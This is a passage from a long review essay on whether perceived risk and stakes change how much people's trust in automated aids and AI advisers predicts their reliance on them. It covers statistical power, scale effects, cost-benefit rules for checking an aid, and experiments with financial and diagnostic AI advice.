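Cover stories can describe harm that researchers could not impose in a laboratory, and imaginary injuries strongly affected choices in Liehner and colleagues' delivery experiment. But participants give up nothing by protecting an imaginary patient, so their choices may show what they think a responsible person would do rather than what they would do with their own time or safety at stake.

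Shaw notes that real losses are hard to arrange. The air-defence participants had received their $50 just before the task, so someone who lost $40 still gained $10 overall. The ramp, by contrast, made people feel at risk, but they knew that a fall could not hurt them.

Economists have studied stakes for longer, using games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Shaw cites studies in which people became more willing to accept a low offer when the sums were larger. Some researchers argue, however, that the first player's offer reflects their willingness to take risks rather than their trust in the other player. The same doubt applies to the air-defence task, where a participant who dislikes gambling might take over more of the teammate's work when $40 is at stake, regardless of how much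 they trust the teammate.

### A changed stake is not a changed perception

Air-defence participants lost money only if they scored below a set standard, so their expected loss depended on their skill as well as the stakes. Suppose a skilled participant in the $40 group has a 5% chance of falling short, and a struggling participant in the $10 group has a 50% chance. The skilled participant would lose $2 on average and the struggling one $5, so the person in the "low-risk" group has more reason to worry. Shaw's account mentions no check of perceived risk, so we cannot tell from it how often this happened.

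Sato and colleagues checked whether the threat of repeating the experiment raised perceived risk, and it clearly did. But the unthreatened group's average of 30 was close to the middle of the scale. This is a problem for testing the view that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake, which requires a group who feel they have almost nothing to lose.

The wording of the check also affects which kind of risk it measures. One question in the ramp experiment asked whether walking over the ramp felt risky, which measures perceived situational risk but not how risky it felt to rely on the aid.

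### People get used to danger

The ramp experiment also shows that perceived risk can fade within a session. Participants rated it after their first and last blocks at each height. The ratings fell mainly at 70 metres, although the virtual drop was just as deep in the last block as in the first. At half a metre, the ratings were low from the start and had little room to fall.

Pilots, nurses and drivers face danger for years rather than one session. If their perceived risk fades in the same way, an experiment on newcomers describes the first week of a job better than the tenth year. People who at first checked an aid carefully because they were afraid might later check it much less, even though a mistake would do just as much harm.

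People may also check less over time because they come to trust an aid that keeps being right. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving experienced participants a new aid at the same height. If they went back to checking, they had probably been checking less because they trusted the old aid, but if they still checked little, they had probably got used to the height. Repeating the sessions over several days would make the test more like everyday work.

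Comparing newcomers with professionals is less informative because the two groups usually also differ in age and training, as the students and soldiers in the convoy task did.

### Whether the samples could detect moderation

Chancey and Handley's flight-task experiment had about 44 people at each level of risk. Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5 at high risk and 0.2 at low risk, which would be strong moderation. To compare two correlations, researchers usually convert each correlation r with Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error about the same size for every value of r:

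z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The correlations become 0.549 and 0.203, a difference of 0.347. With n people per group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 / (n − 3)), or 0.221 when n is 44. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.433, to be significant at the 5% level.

That is more than the true difference. An experiment that found correlations of exactly 0.5 and 0.2 would give a p-value of 0.12, so the researchers would report no significant moderation. The result would be significant only if chance exaggerated the difference by at least a quarter, which would happen about one time in three.

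| People per group | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 15, as in the air-defence task if the groups were equal | 14% |
| 19, as in Sato and colleagues' experiment | 17% |
| 44, as in the flight-task experiment | 35% |
| 134 | 80% |

Real experiments need even more people, because errors in questionnaires and behavioural measures weaken correlations. If these errors shrink both correlations by a quarter, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them requires about 270 people per group.

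Experiments need fewer participants when each person faces both levels of risk, because each serves as their own comparison. This helps explain how the Michigan driving study found significant moderation with only 37 drivers. But in a sample that small, effects that reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

### Reliance near 0% or 100%

Even a large sample can mislead if nearly everyone relies on the aid or nearly everyone refuses it. The invented figures below show the share of people who rely on an aid, and the last column gives the odds ratio. The odds of relying are the number of people who rely for each person who doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4 means the odds are four times as high among trusting people as among distrustful ones.

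| | Distrustful people | Trusting people | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A, low stakes | 90% | 97% | 7 points | 4 |
| Experiment A, high stakes | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4 |
| Experiment B, low stakes | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4 |
| Experiment B, high stakes | 67% | 97% | 30 points | 16 |

In experiment A, trust multiplies the odds by 4 at both levels of risk. Comparing percentages still shows a large interaction, because at low stakes the distrustful people are already at 90%, which leaves the trusting people little room to be higher. In experiment B, trust has a much stronger effect on the odds at high stakes, but comparing percentages shows no interaction because the trusting people are almost at 100%.

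The most convincing evidence of moderation would be an interaction in which higher stakes make trusting people rely more and distrustful people rely less, because no choice of scale can create or remove that pattern. Without it, experimenters can use a pilot study to adjust how much effort checking takes until about half of the participants rely on the aid. They can also record more detailed behaviour, such as how many gauges a person reads, rather than only whether the person followed the advice.

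### When perceived risk is a result of trust

Perceived risk may depend partly on trust. A driver in fog who trusts a collision warning may feel safer because of that trust, although the trust does not change the fog. If so, researchers cannot treat perceived risk as an independent moderator.

Doing so can make perceived risk appear to moderate the relationship between trust and reliance when it does not. This can happen, for example, when reliance depends only on trust and levels off as it approaches 100%, and people who trust the aid less perceive more risk.

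| Trust (0–10) | Perceived risk | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | High | 40% |
| 4 | High | 70% |
| 6 | Low | 85% |
| 8 | Low | 90% |

Each point of trust adds 15 percentage points of reliance among people who perceive high risk and 2.5 among those who perceive low risk. A researcher would conclude that trust matters six times as much when people feel at risk, although risk has no effect on anyone's behaviour in this example. Randomly assigning the stakes prevents this error because the stakes then cannot depend on a participant's trust.

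### An experiment with a human-like financial adviser

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested whether making a chatbot seem human lowers perceived risk by raising trust. They analysed answers from 1,256 people who had asked an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a computer image or a photograph of a man, a code or the name "David", and a machine-like or human-like writing style. Each person saw one of the eight combinations, assigned at random.

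After receiving a recommendation, participants rated how human the adviser seemed and how risky it would be to follow the advice. They also rated two kinds of trust, which Reani and colleagues call cognitive trust (belief in the adviser's competence) and affective trust (a sense of its warmth and goodwill).

Each extra point of perceived human-likeness in the adviser went with 0.22 points more cognitive trust, and each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk. The indirect effect of human-likeness on perceived risk was therefore −0.07 points on a seven-point scale.

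Overall, however, people who found the adviser more human felt slightly less safe following it. Among people with equal cognitive trust, each additional point of human-likeness went with 0.15 points more perceived risk, and including the indirect effect reduces this to 0.08. According to the abstract, both kinds of trust reduce risk, but in the regressions people with more affective trust perceived slightly more risk, and in the main structural model the two were not significantly linked.

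The indirect effect was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance (−0.09) than among those who said they knew a lot (−0.06). Reani and colleagues tested this difference directly with the index of moderated mediation, whose interval excluded zero.

Random assignment makes it possible to test what the adviser's design caused. The human-like writing style made the adviser seem slightly more human, but the eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings of how human it seemed and had no significant effect on either kind of trust. The experiment therefore does not show that human-like design lowers perceived risk through trust. Even if every link from design to trust to perceived risk were causal, the most human-like version would lower perceived risk through cognitive trust by only about 0.04 points compared with the most machine-like one.

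Participants filled in the trust and risk questionnaires at the same time, after the task. Someone who thought the investment was risky might have trusted the adviser less for recommending it, which would produce the same correlation. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results "suggest but do not prove" that trust reduces perceived risk. They also did not measure reliance, since nobody had to invest any money.

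The direction of influence between trust and perceived risk is just as uncertain in Avetisyan and colleagues' study of recorded rides. The car's errors lowered trust and raised perceived risk, but they could have had each effect separately, without trust affecting perceived risk or the reverse.

### Competing models from online shopping

Researchers who study online shopping have disagreed for more than twenty years about how trust and risk are related. Gefen, Rao and Tractinsky (2003), in *The conceptualization of trust, risk and their electronic commerce*, complained that researchers kept proposing their own versions of the relationship without regard to earlier ones. Mou and Cohen (2013), in *Trust and Risk in Consumer Acceptance of e-Services*, combined 52 studies to compare the models.

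The correlation between trust and perceived risk averaged −0.38, but individual results ranged from −0.81 to +0.26. Part of the variation depended on what people were trusting. The correlation was −0.43 for trust in the seller or service provider and −0.24 for trust in the website or technology. Trust in an automated aid is arguably closer to trust in the website or technology.

Mou and Cohen attribute two simple models to Gefen and colleagues. In one, trust and perceived risk separately affect a customer's intention to use a service. In the other, trust lowers perceived risk, and perceived risk alone affects intention, so risk is a mediator. Neither fitted the combined data well. In the best model, trust lowered perceived risk and also affected intention in other ways, so Mou and Cohen concluded that trust comes before risk.

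But a good fit cannot show whether trust affects perceived risk or the reverse. They also tested two models in which trust and perceived risk both affect intention. In one, trust lowers perceived risk, and in the other, perceived risk lowers trust. Both fitted perfectly, because each has enough paths to reproduce all three correlations, so the data cannot distinguish between them. After correction for measurement error, those correlations were −0.44 between trust and perceived risk, 0.52 between trust and intention, and −0.44 between perceived risk and intention. If trust comes first, these figures imply that about 22% of its effect on intention operates through perceived risk. If perceived risk comes first, about 40% of its effect on intention operates through trust. Reversing the arrow between trust and perceived risk in the preferred model would also leave its fit unchanged.

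In a later thesis, Mou (2015) questioned the same customers repeatedly, which can help show whether trust or perceived risk changes first. Something else, such as news of a data breach, could still change both.

None of these mediator models includes an interaction, so they do not test whether risk changes the effect of trust. Other consumer studies did test this. In *Risk as moderator of the trust-loyalty relationship*, a study of a car brand's customers, when customers perceived little risk, satisfaction with the brand mattered but trust did not. This resembles the view that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake, although the study measured the risk customers perceived rather than assigning risk experimentally.

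*The moderating role of perceived risk on trust in e-banking* (2009) reports that trust in a bank's website changed how strongly perceived risk affected customers' willingness to bank online, which treats trust as the moderator instead of risk. The equation for moderation can't be used to decide between the two descriptions, because b3 measures both. If fog increases the effect of each point of trust by 5 percentage points, then each point of trust also makes the effect of fog 5 percentage points more positive. Calling one variable the moderator is a causal claim that has to be justified by the design of the study.

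### An experiment that would separate the accounts

An experimenter could settle much of this by randomly varying both trust and stakes. To vary trust, half of the participants could practise with an aid that is right 95% of the time, and half with one that is right 75% of the time. In the main task, the aid would be right 85% of the time for everyone. Within each half, some participants, chosen at random, would have nothing to lose. The others could lose money they had earned in an earlier task, because they would feel that loss more than the loss of a gift.

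Before the main task, participants would rate how much they trusted the aid, how dangerous the situation felt, and how dangerous it felt to depend on the aid. A few groups would skip these questions, in case answering them changed how people behaved. The main measure of reliance would be how often participants accepted the aid's advice without checking it.

| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
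| Trust guides reliance only when something is at stake | The practice round affects reliance only among people who could lose money |
| Higher stakes make people rely less | People who could lose money check more, whichever practice round they had |
| Danger turns people towards the machine | People who could lose money check less |
| Trust lowers perceived risk | People who practised with the better aid perceive less risk at the same stakes |

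An experimenter could test whether the source of the risk matters by splitting the participants with money at stake into two groups. One group would lose money for any wrong answer, and the other only for wrong answers they had accepted from the aid.

The practice round might affect behaviour without changing trust, since people who practised with the worse aid would also have got used to checking it. Repeating the experiment with a written description of the aid's past record instead of practice would show whether habit explained the result. The experiment would give firmer evidence about the effects of stakes than about the effects of perceived risk, because participants' perceived risk would be measured rather than assigned.

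Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the better practice round raised reliance by 0.5 standard deviations when money was at stake and by 0.2 when it was not. The experiment would need about 1,400 people, in four equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 350 would be enough if each person worked at both levels of stakes and their reliance at the two levels correlated at 0.5.

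## What a sensible person should do as the stakes rise

Whether a bookkeeper should start checking a program's sums when a tax return is due depends on how often the program makes mistakes, how much a mistake would cost and how long the checking takes. Many experiments on risk report only whether reliance rose or fell, and either change could be an improvement.

To tell whether people's reliance was sensible, a researcher has to work out what someone who knew these figures would do to keep their average loss as low as possible. The answer depends on whether people can check the aid and whether both kinds of error cause the same loss.

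### When nobody can check the answer

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. The person must choose between the aid's answer and their own, and cannot check either.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Average loss when following the aid | Average loss when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $2 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $200 |

Following the aid is better at both levels, and its advantage grows from $1 when the stake is $10 to $100 when the stake is $1,000. Someone who follows the aid at $10 but rejects it at $1,000, only because more is at stake, is making a mistake. Disliking risk doesn't justify this, because the answer will be either right or wrong, and a cautious person should also prefer the option that is less likely to be wrong.

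The experiments on algorithm aversion come close to this case. Filiz and colleagues call it a "tragedy" that students were most likely to reject an algorithm they knew to be better when errors would do the most harm. But the students' pay was the same however serious the scenario. In the 2026 experiment, Filiz and colleagues kept pay constant because each student saw only one version and could not have noticed a difference in pay. They suggest a follow-up in which each student makes both decisions and earns more for the serious one.

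Working alone also takes effort, which matters more when little is at stake. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when a person should accept an AI's answer:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. As the reward and penalty grow, the last term shrinks towards zero and only accuracy matters.

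In this example, a person is right 80% of the time, and working out an answer themselves costs $1 in effort. They should accept an aid's answer if the aid is at least 70% accurate when $10 is at stake, or at least 79.9% accurate when $1,000 is at stake. An aid that is right 75% of the time is therefore worth following at $10 but not at $1,000. An aid that is more accurate than the person is worth following at any stakes.

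But people may not know how accurate they are. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions. This was more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI.

Such overconfidence could explain why some people abandon a better aid as the stakes rise. Suppose the person who is right 80% of the time believes they are right 95% of the time. At $10, they think working alone would save them an average of 50 cents compared with following the aid, which is right 90% of the time. That isn't worth $1 of effort, so they follow the aid. At $1,000, the same overconfidence makes them think working alone would save them $50, so they reject the aid and lose an average of $101 more than if they had followed it, including the effort.

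### When the person can check

Now suppose the aid is wrong 5% of the time, and a check that always reveals the right answer costs $2. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

If an aid is wrong 5% of the time, skipping a $2 check loses 50 cents on average when an error costs $10, and $50 when an error costs $1,000. A sensible person would therefore check only in the second case, even if they trust the aid equally in both.

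Dividing the cost of the check by the loss gives the lowest error rate at which checking is worthwhile.

| Loss from an error | Error rate that justifies a $2 check |
|---|---|
| $10 | 20% |
| $40 | 5% |
| $100 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 0.2% |

When $1,000 is at stake, even someone who believes the aid is right 99% of the time should check it. Trust then predicts little about who checks, as in the control-room pump example, so a weak link between trust and reliance at high stakes can mean that people are acting sensibly.

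Checking an aid is different from rejecting it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. The table applies these options to the aid that is wrong 5% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. It includes the $2 cost of checking but, for simplicity, leaves out the effort of working alone.

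| Action | Average cost if an error costs $10 | Average cost if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | $0.50 | $50 |
| Check, then decide | $2 | $2 |
| Work alone | $2 | $200 |

With $1,000 at stake, checking is the best option and working alone is the worst. An experimenter who measures reliance as unchecked acceptance would record both as low reliance, even though the person who checks uses the aid's answer 95% of the time.

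Real checks are imperfect, and a bad one can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a person's check catches half of the aid's errors but also wrongly flags 5% of its correct answers. Out of 2,000 answers, the aid gets 100 wrong. The check corrects 50 of these but overturns 95 correct answers, so a person who always follows it ends up with 145 wrong answers, 45 more than the aid alone. These extra errors do more harm as the stakes rise, so the person would do better to accept the aid's answers or find a better check.

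People also have to decide which answers to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain an AI was. With one of them, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the questions the AI got wrong and 40% of those it got right. Without any display of uncertainty, people did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

### What people do when the costs change

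Few experiments vary both the cost of an error and the cost of checking. *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs* (Ezer, Fisk and Rogers, 2008) varied both, with 16 people aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74. Participants did a counting task with an imperfect aid, and reliance was the share of trials in which they agreed with the aid without counting.

People relied less on the aid when errors cost more, as they should under the rule. But they generally relied on it too little, so they did more counting than was worthwhile. According to the abstract, reliance also rose when checking cost less. Under the rule it should fall, because a check that costs less is worth making more often, though the abstract's wording may be a slip.

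Younger adults adjusted their reliance to the costs more than older adults did. In *Progress Report Summary*, Rogers says the aim was to find out whether people can behave optimally with an aid, and reports no significant age difference in overall reliance. With 16 people in each group, the study would probably have detected only a very large difference.

Experiments with AI advice also suggest that people respond to both costs. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They measured overreliance by how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

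Overreliance was higher in harder mazes, where checking the AI's answer took more effort. In the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced overreliance, because people could see whether the route worked. Written directions such as "left, left, up" did not help, presumably because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the display colored the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong answer.

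Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the reward, paying 114 people 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents. Half of the participants also saw the highlighted route, which made checking easier. On the scale of the statistical models, the highlighting reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the higher reward did.

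Explanations that don't make checking easier can increase overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when the AI cited sources, which people could look up.

Some people say they follow a similar rule. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check an AI's answers. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said how much they checked depended on the consequences of an error. One said they checked more when a wrong answer would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it. The first reason concerns the size of the loss, and the other two concern the chance of an error.

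### When the advice is nearly always wrong

People can respond to higher stakes in the right direction and still lose money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Across three experiments with 2,508 people, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The others had no money at stake.

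In the second of these experiments, people could ask for advice on each of six questions, and did so 5.3 times on average with no money at stake and 4.5 times with money at stake. Having money at stake also raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 11% to 16%, and the share they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people with money at stake must have ignored the advice more often or looked for answers elsewhere.

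Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked elsewhere. But in these two experiments, having money at stake did not make people without AI advice more accurate, although they had just as much reason to search. The improvement among people with AI advice therefore probably came from ignoring the advice.

In the second experiment, people had money at stake and still did worse than if they had declined every question, which would have lost them nothing. Those who could ask the AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, mostly because they declined to answer much more often.

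Whether the people with AI advice behaved foolishly depends on what they could have known. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of the three experiments, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If that rating represents a probability, answering was sensible given their beliefs, and their mistake was believing the AI.

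Shaw and Nave (a different Shaw from the air-defence researcher) also found that incentives had a limited effect. Rewards and feedback on each question changed how well people did, but faulty AI advice still made them less accurate. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice.

### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose an alarm warns of faults in a machine. When it sounds, there is a fault 30% of the time. Stopping the machine to fix any fault costs $50 and prevents all damage. If a neglected fault would do $1,000 of damage, ignoring the alarm loses $300 on average, so the operator should spend the $50 even though most alarms are false. Responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 5% ($50 divided by $1,000).

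High stakes can therefore justify complying with an alarm one does not trust. In Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical plant study, by contrast, a needless repair was as bad as a missed fault, so it made sense to ignore alarms that were right 30% of the time.

The same calculation applies when the alarm is silent. Suppose each silent hour still carries a 1% chance of a fault, and stopping the machine to check also costs $50.

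| Damage from a neglected fault | When the alarm sounds | When the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Ignore it ($30 average loss) | Carry on ($1 average loss) |
| $1,000 | Respond ($300 average loss if ignored) | Carry on ($10 average loss) |
| $10,000 | Respond ($3,000 average loss if ignored) | Stop and look ($100 average loss if not) |

As the stakes rise, a sensible operator first complies more with the alarm and then relies less, in the narrow sense, on its silence, even though the operator's trust stays the same. If an experimenter combined the two behaviours into one score, the changes could cancel out.

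Higher stakes can also justify ignoring an aid that people trust. Suppose a program recommends a treatment, and such recommendations are right 90% of the time. If a needless treatment does $950 worth of harm and withholding a necessary one does $50 worth, a doctor should treat only when the chance that the patient needs it is above 95% (950 divided by 1,000). Because 90% falls short of that, the doctor should decline the recommendation, however much they trust the program. An experimenter therefore has to specify which error has become more harmful in order to predict how reliance should change.

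### Caution, blame and limited attention

These calculations assume that people care only about their average loss. Many people would pay more than their average loss to avoid a large one, which is why they buy insurance. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 times and an error costs $1,000, a $2 check prevents an average loss of only $1, but a cautious person might reasonably pay for it. Some checking beyond the threshold therefore reflects a dislike of risk rather than a poor opinion of the aid.

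Blame can make it sensible for a person to reject an aid that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and an employee is right 80% of the time, with $1,000 at stake and no way to check the aid's answer. The employee is held responsible for the $1,000 after any error, and also suffers $1,500 in career damage if the error came from following the aid. Following the aid then costs the employee $250 on average, compared with $200 for working alone, even though it would halve the employer's expected loss from errors. If people instead blamed the employee more for overriding the aid, the employee would have a reason to follow even an aid that is less accurate than they are.

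Attention is also limited, so checking one answer can mean neglecting another. Suppose a nurse has 40 doses to give by pump and time to check 10. The nurse should check the 10 with the highest expected harm. If every dose became twice as dangerous, the same 10 would still come first, so overall reliance on the pump should not change. If only one drug became more dangerous, the nurse should move a check to that drug and rely more on the pump for another.

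Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. This is sensible if the AI is right more often when it is confident, because checking is then less likely to find an error.

### Which behaviour shows a mistake

Rejecting an aid most clearly shows poor calibration when people cannot check the aid, know that it is more accurate than the alternative, and would lose the same from either kind of error. Rejection is hard to judge without knowing whether these conditions hold. For example, when Lyons and Stokes's participants turned from the human adviser towards the map, whether they were right depends on how accurate each source was.

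Even when people appear to reject an aid, they may not distrust it. In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 180 people classified distorted photographs and could either accept an AI's answer or solve each one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved it themselves. The bonus reduced the share of AI answers people accepted from 51% to 13%.

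On photographs where the AI was better than people, acceptance fell from 73% to 30%, but accuracy rose slightly, from 81% to 84%. Many people had chosen to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, as some of them admitted. Their actual use of the advice therefore fell much less than their recorded reliance, so the drop in acceptance was a less serious mistake than it looks.

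Extra checking is a sign of poor calibration only if its burden outweighs the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the ramp experiment, a few more seconds of checking at 70 metres was worth it to avoid a frightening fall. Ezer and colleagues' finding that people relied too little on the aid is more informative because the experimenters set the penalties for both errors and checks. A person who does not check more when errors become much more serious may also be poorly calibrated, unless they already check everything or have no time to spare.

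Whether it makes sense to intervene depends on what the aid would have done alone. In Satterfield's air-defence experiment, the value of an intervention depended on how likely the automated teammate was to destroy that target, so we can't tell from the total number of interventions how many were mistakes.

Researchers on AI advice often judge people's reliance by whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, a person who sensibly skips a $2 check when only $10 is at stake counts as over-relying whenever the aid is wrong. The same problem affects Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze results. If checking a maze takes a minute and a participant values a minute at 10 cents, checking to earn a 1-cent reward would be a waste even if the AI were always wrong.

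A fairer measure is how much more a person's choice costs, on average, than the best choice given the information they had. With the aid that is wrong 5% of the time, a needless check when $10 is at stake wastes $1.50, while skipping the check when $1,000 is at stake wastes $48.

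## Whether the findings hold for AI advice in high-stakes decisions

A collision warning does one job and makes the same beep every time, whereas an AI chatbot can give fluent, reasoned answers about whether to sell shares or whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot may be reliable on one of these subjects and poor on the other, while its answers sound equally confident on both. A person who doubts an answer can most easily ask the chatbot again, but that isn't an independent check.

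Results from studies of alarms and simulators might not apply to AI advice, partly because people make more decisions when they use a chatbot. They choose whether to ask, whether to check the answer and whether to act on it, and perceived risk could affect each choice differently.

The link between trust and reliance seems to hold for AI advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more were more likely to use it and less likely to check its answer against other sources. A researcher has to compare decisions with different stakes to find out whether that link changes with risk.

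### A test of moderation with financial advice

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to judge advice given to fictional people facing a financial decision. The eight scenarios covered every combination of low or high stakes, low or high uncertainty about future events, and low or high verifiability, meaning how far an established financial principle could settle the question.

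| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, hard to verify | Sharing a rental or living alone | Graduate school or staying in work |
| Low uncertainty, easy to verify | Paying off a credit card or buying a laptop | Repaying high-interest debt |
| High uncertainty, hard to verify | Travel insurance | Long-term investment plan |
| High uncertainty, easy to verify | Saving or investing a bonus | Too much money in one company's shares |

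An AI model wrote the advice for each scenario. The researchers then rewrote it in the style of a financial planner and of an online forum, without changing the recommendation. Depending on the group, participants saw a correct label for the source, a wrong label or none. Each person judged four pieces of advice by answering ten questions on a seven-point scale, which gave 1,140 sets of ratings.

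Trust was the strongest correlate of intended reliance. With the other judgements held constant, trust ratings one standard deviation higher were associated with intended reliance 0.594 standard deviations higher. The next strongest correlate, the overall quality of the advice, had a coefficient of 0.206.

People's concern about the safety of the advice was 0.44 standard deviations higher in the high-stakes scenarios than in the low-stakes ones, their trust was 0.11 lower and their intended reliance was 0.16 lower. This fits the view that higher stakes make people rely less on advice, but there were only four scenarios at each level of stakes, and they also differed in subject.

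Kapadia and colleagues tested whether stakes changed how strongly people's judgements predicted intended reliance, and found no significant change (χ² = 5.22 with 6 degrees of freedom, p = .737 after correction for multiple tests). This is at most weak evidence against moderation.

The test combined six interactions, one between stakes and trust and five between stakes and other judgements. If stakes changed only the effect of trust, this joint test would need about 1.7 times as many ratings as a test of the trust interaction alone to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the trust interaction accounted for the whole χ² of 5.22, testing it alone would give an uncorrected p-value of about .02. Kapadia and colleagues did not report that test.

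A larger sample would not solve the other problems. Participants received $3 whatever they answered, so they had nothing to lose in a "high-stakes" scenario. The study also measured reliance as an intention, using a question much like the one for trust. The trust question asked whether participants would trust the advice in the fictional person's situation, and the reliance question asked whether they would feel comfortable following it. Answers to such similar questions will agree closely at any level of stakes. Under Mayer and colleagues' threshold rule, risk matters when a person has to act, and rating comfort doesn't require anyone to act.

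Trust predicted intended reliance slightly more strongly among people who knew more about finance, with a coefficient 0.039 higher for each standard deviation of financial knowledge (p = .002 after correction). Since the experiment could detect an interaction this small, its sample may have been large enough for a useful test of the interaction between stakes and trust alone, if the participants had been making real decisions.

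The same recommendation raised 0.25 standard deviations less concern about safety in the planner's style than in the AI's style. Research on alarms has no comparable result.

### When people had to decide

David Johnson (2026) measured decisions instead of intentions, in a paper that shares the main title *Raising the Stakes* with the earlier experiment on fake reviews. Participants decided from images whether invented creatures made of blocks had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI's recommendations, 28 of which were right.

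| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the disease | Mild | Life-threatening |
| Bonus on offer | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the bonus reached zero | 60% | 75% |
| Bonus for always following the AI | £1.00 | Nothing |

The last row assumes that the bonus shrank evenly between the two accuracy levels. On the terms participants heard, blind agreement with the AI was a worse strategy when the stakes were higher. (Everyone actually received £4.50 at the end.)

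People in the raised-stakes group followed wrong advice more often, not less often as Johnson had expected, although they took longer over each decision. Neither accuracy nor trust differed significantly between the groups, and median trust was 3.38 out of 5 in both.

Johnson concludes that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates suggest only that extra time didn't help them, with no clear sign that it did harm. Among people who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds of keeping the right answer when stakes were low. When stakes were raised, extra time made almost no difference, because the interaction between time and stakes cancelled the benefit (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1).

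The experiment was also small, with 52 people after exclusions. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so the people offered £4.50 may not have felt that more was at stake. Johnson did not report whether trust predicted reliance more strongly in one group than in the other.

Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. People spotting fake reviews used an AI's advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, and the film-quiz players in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments asked for advice less often when they could lose money. The alternatives to relying on advice may explain part of the difference. Quiz players could decline to answer, whereas Johnson's participants had to diagnose every image and could check the AI only by looking at the image again. Johnson suggests that people who felt unsure of their own judgement deferred to the AI under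 pressure, which resembles the view that people rely more on automation when they perceive danger.

### Trust ratings can exaggerate the effect of risk

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of trust in AI and reports that few measured behaviour. It describes an experiment by Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler in which high risk lowered trust in an AI relative to a human adviser, but changed stated trust more than actual reliance. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck similarly found that after an AI made errors, people's reliance on it fell less than their trust.

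Six studies from a search of one database are a small basis for a general claim, and Fike and colleagues describe the review as focused rather than comprehensive. The gap is still a reason to be careful with experiments that measure only trust.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 participants to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image. This false alarm was either severe or minor, and it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

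Severe errors lowered trust more than minor ones, especially at the end, when average trust was 2.72 out of 5 after a severe error and 3.35 after a minor one. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer significant (p = .08).

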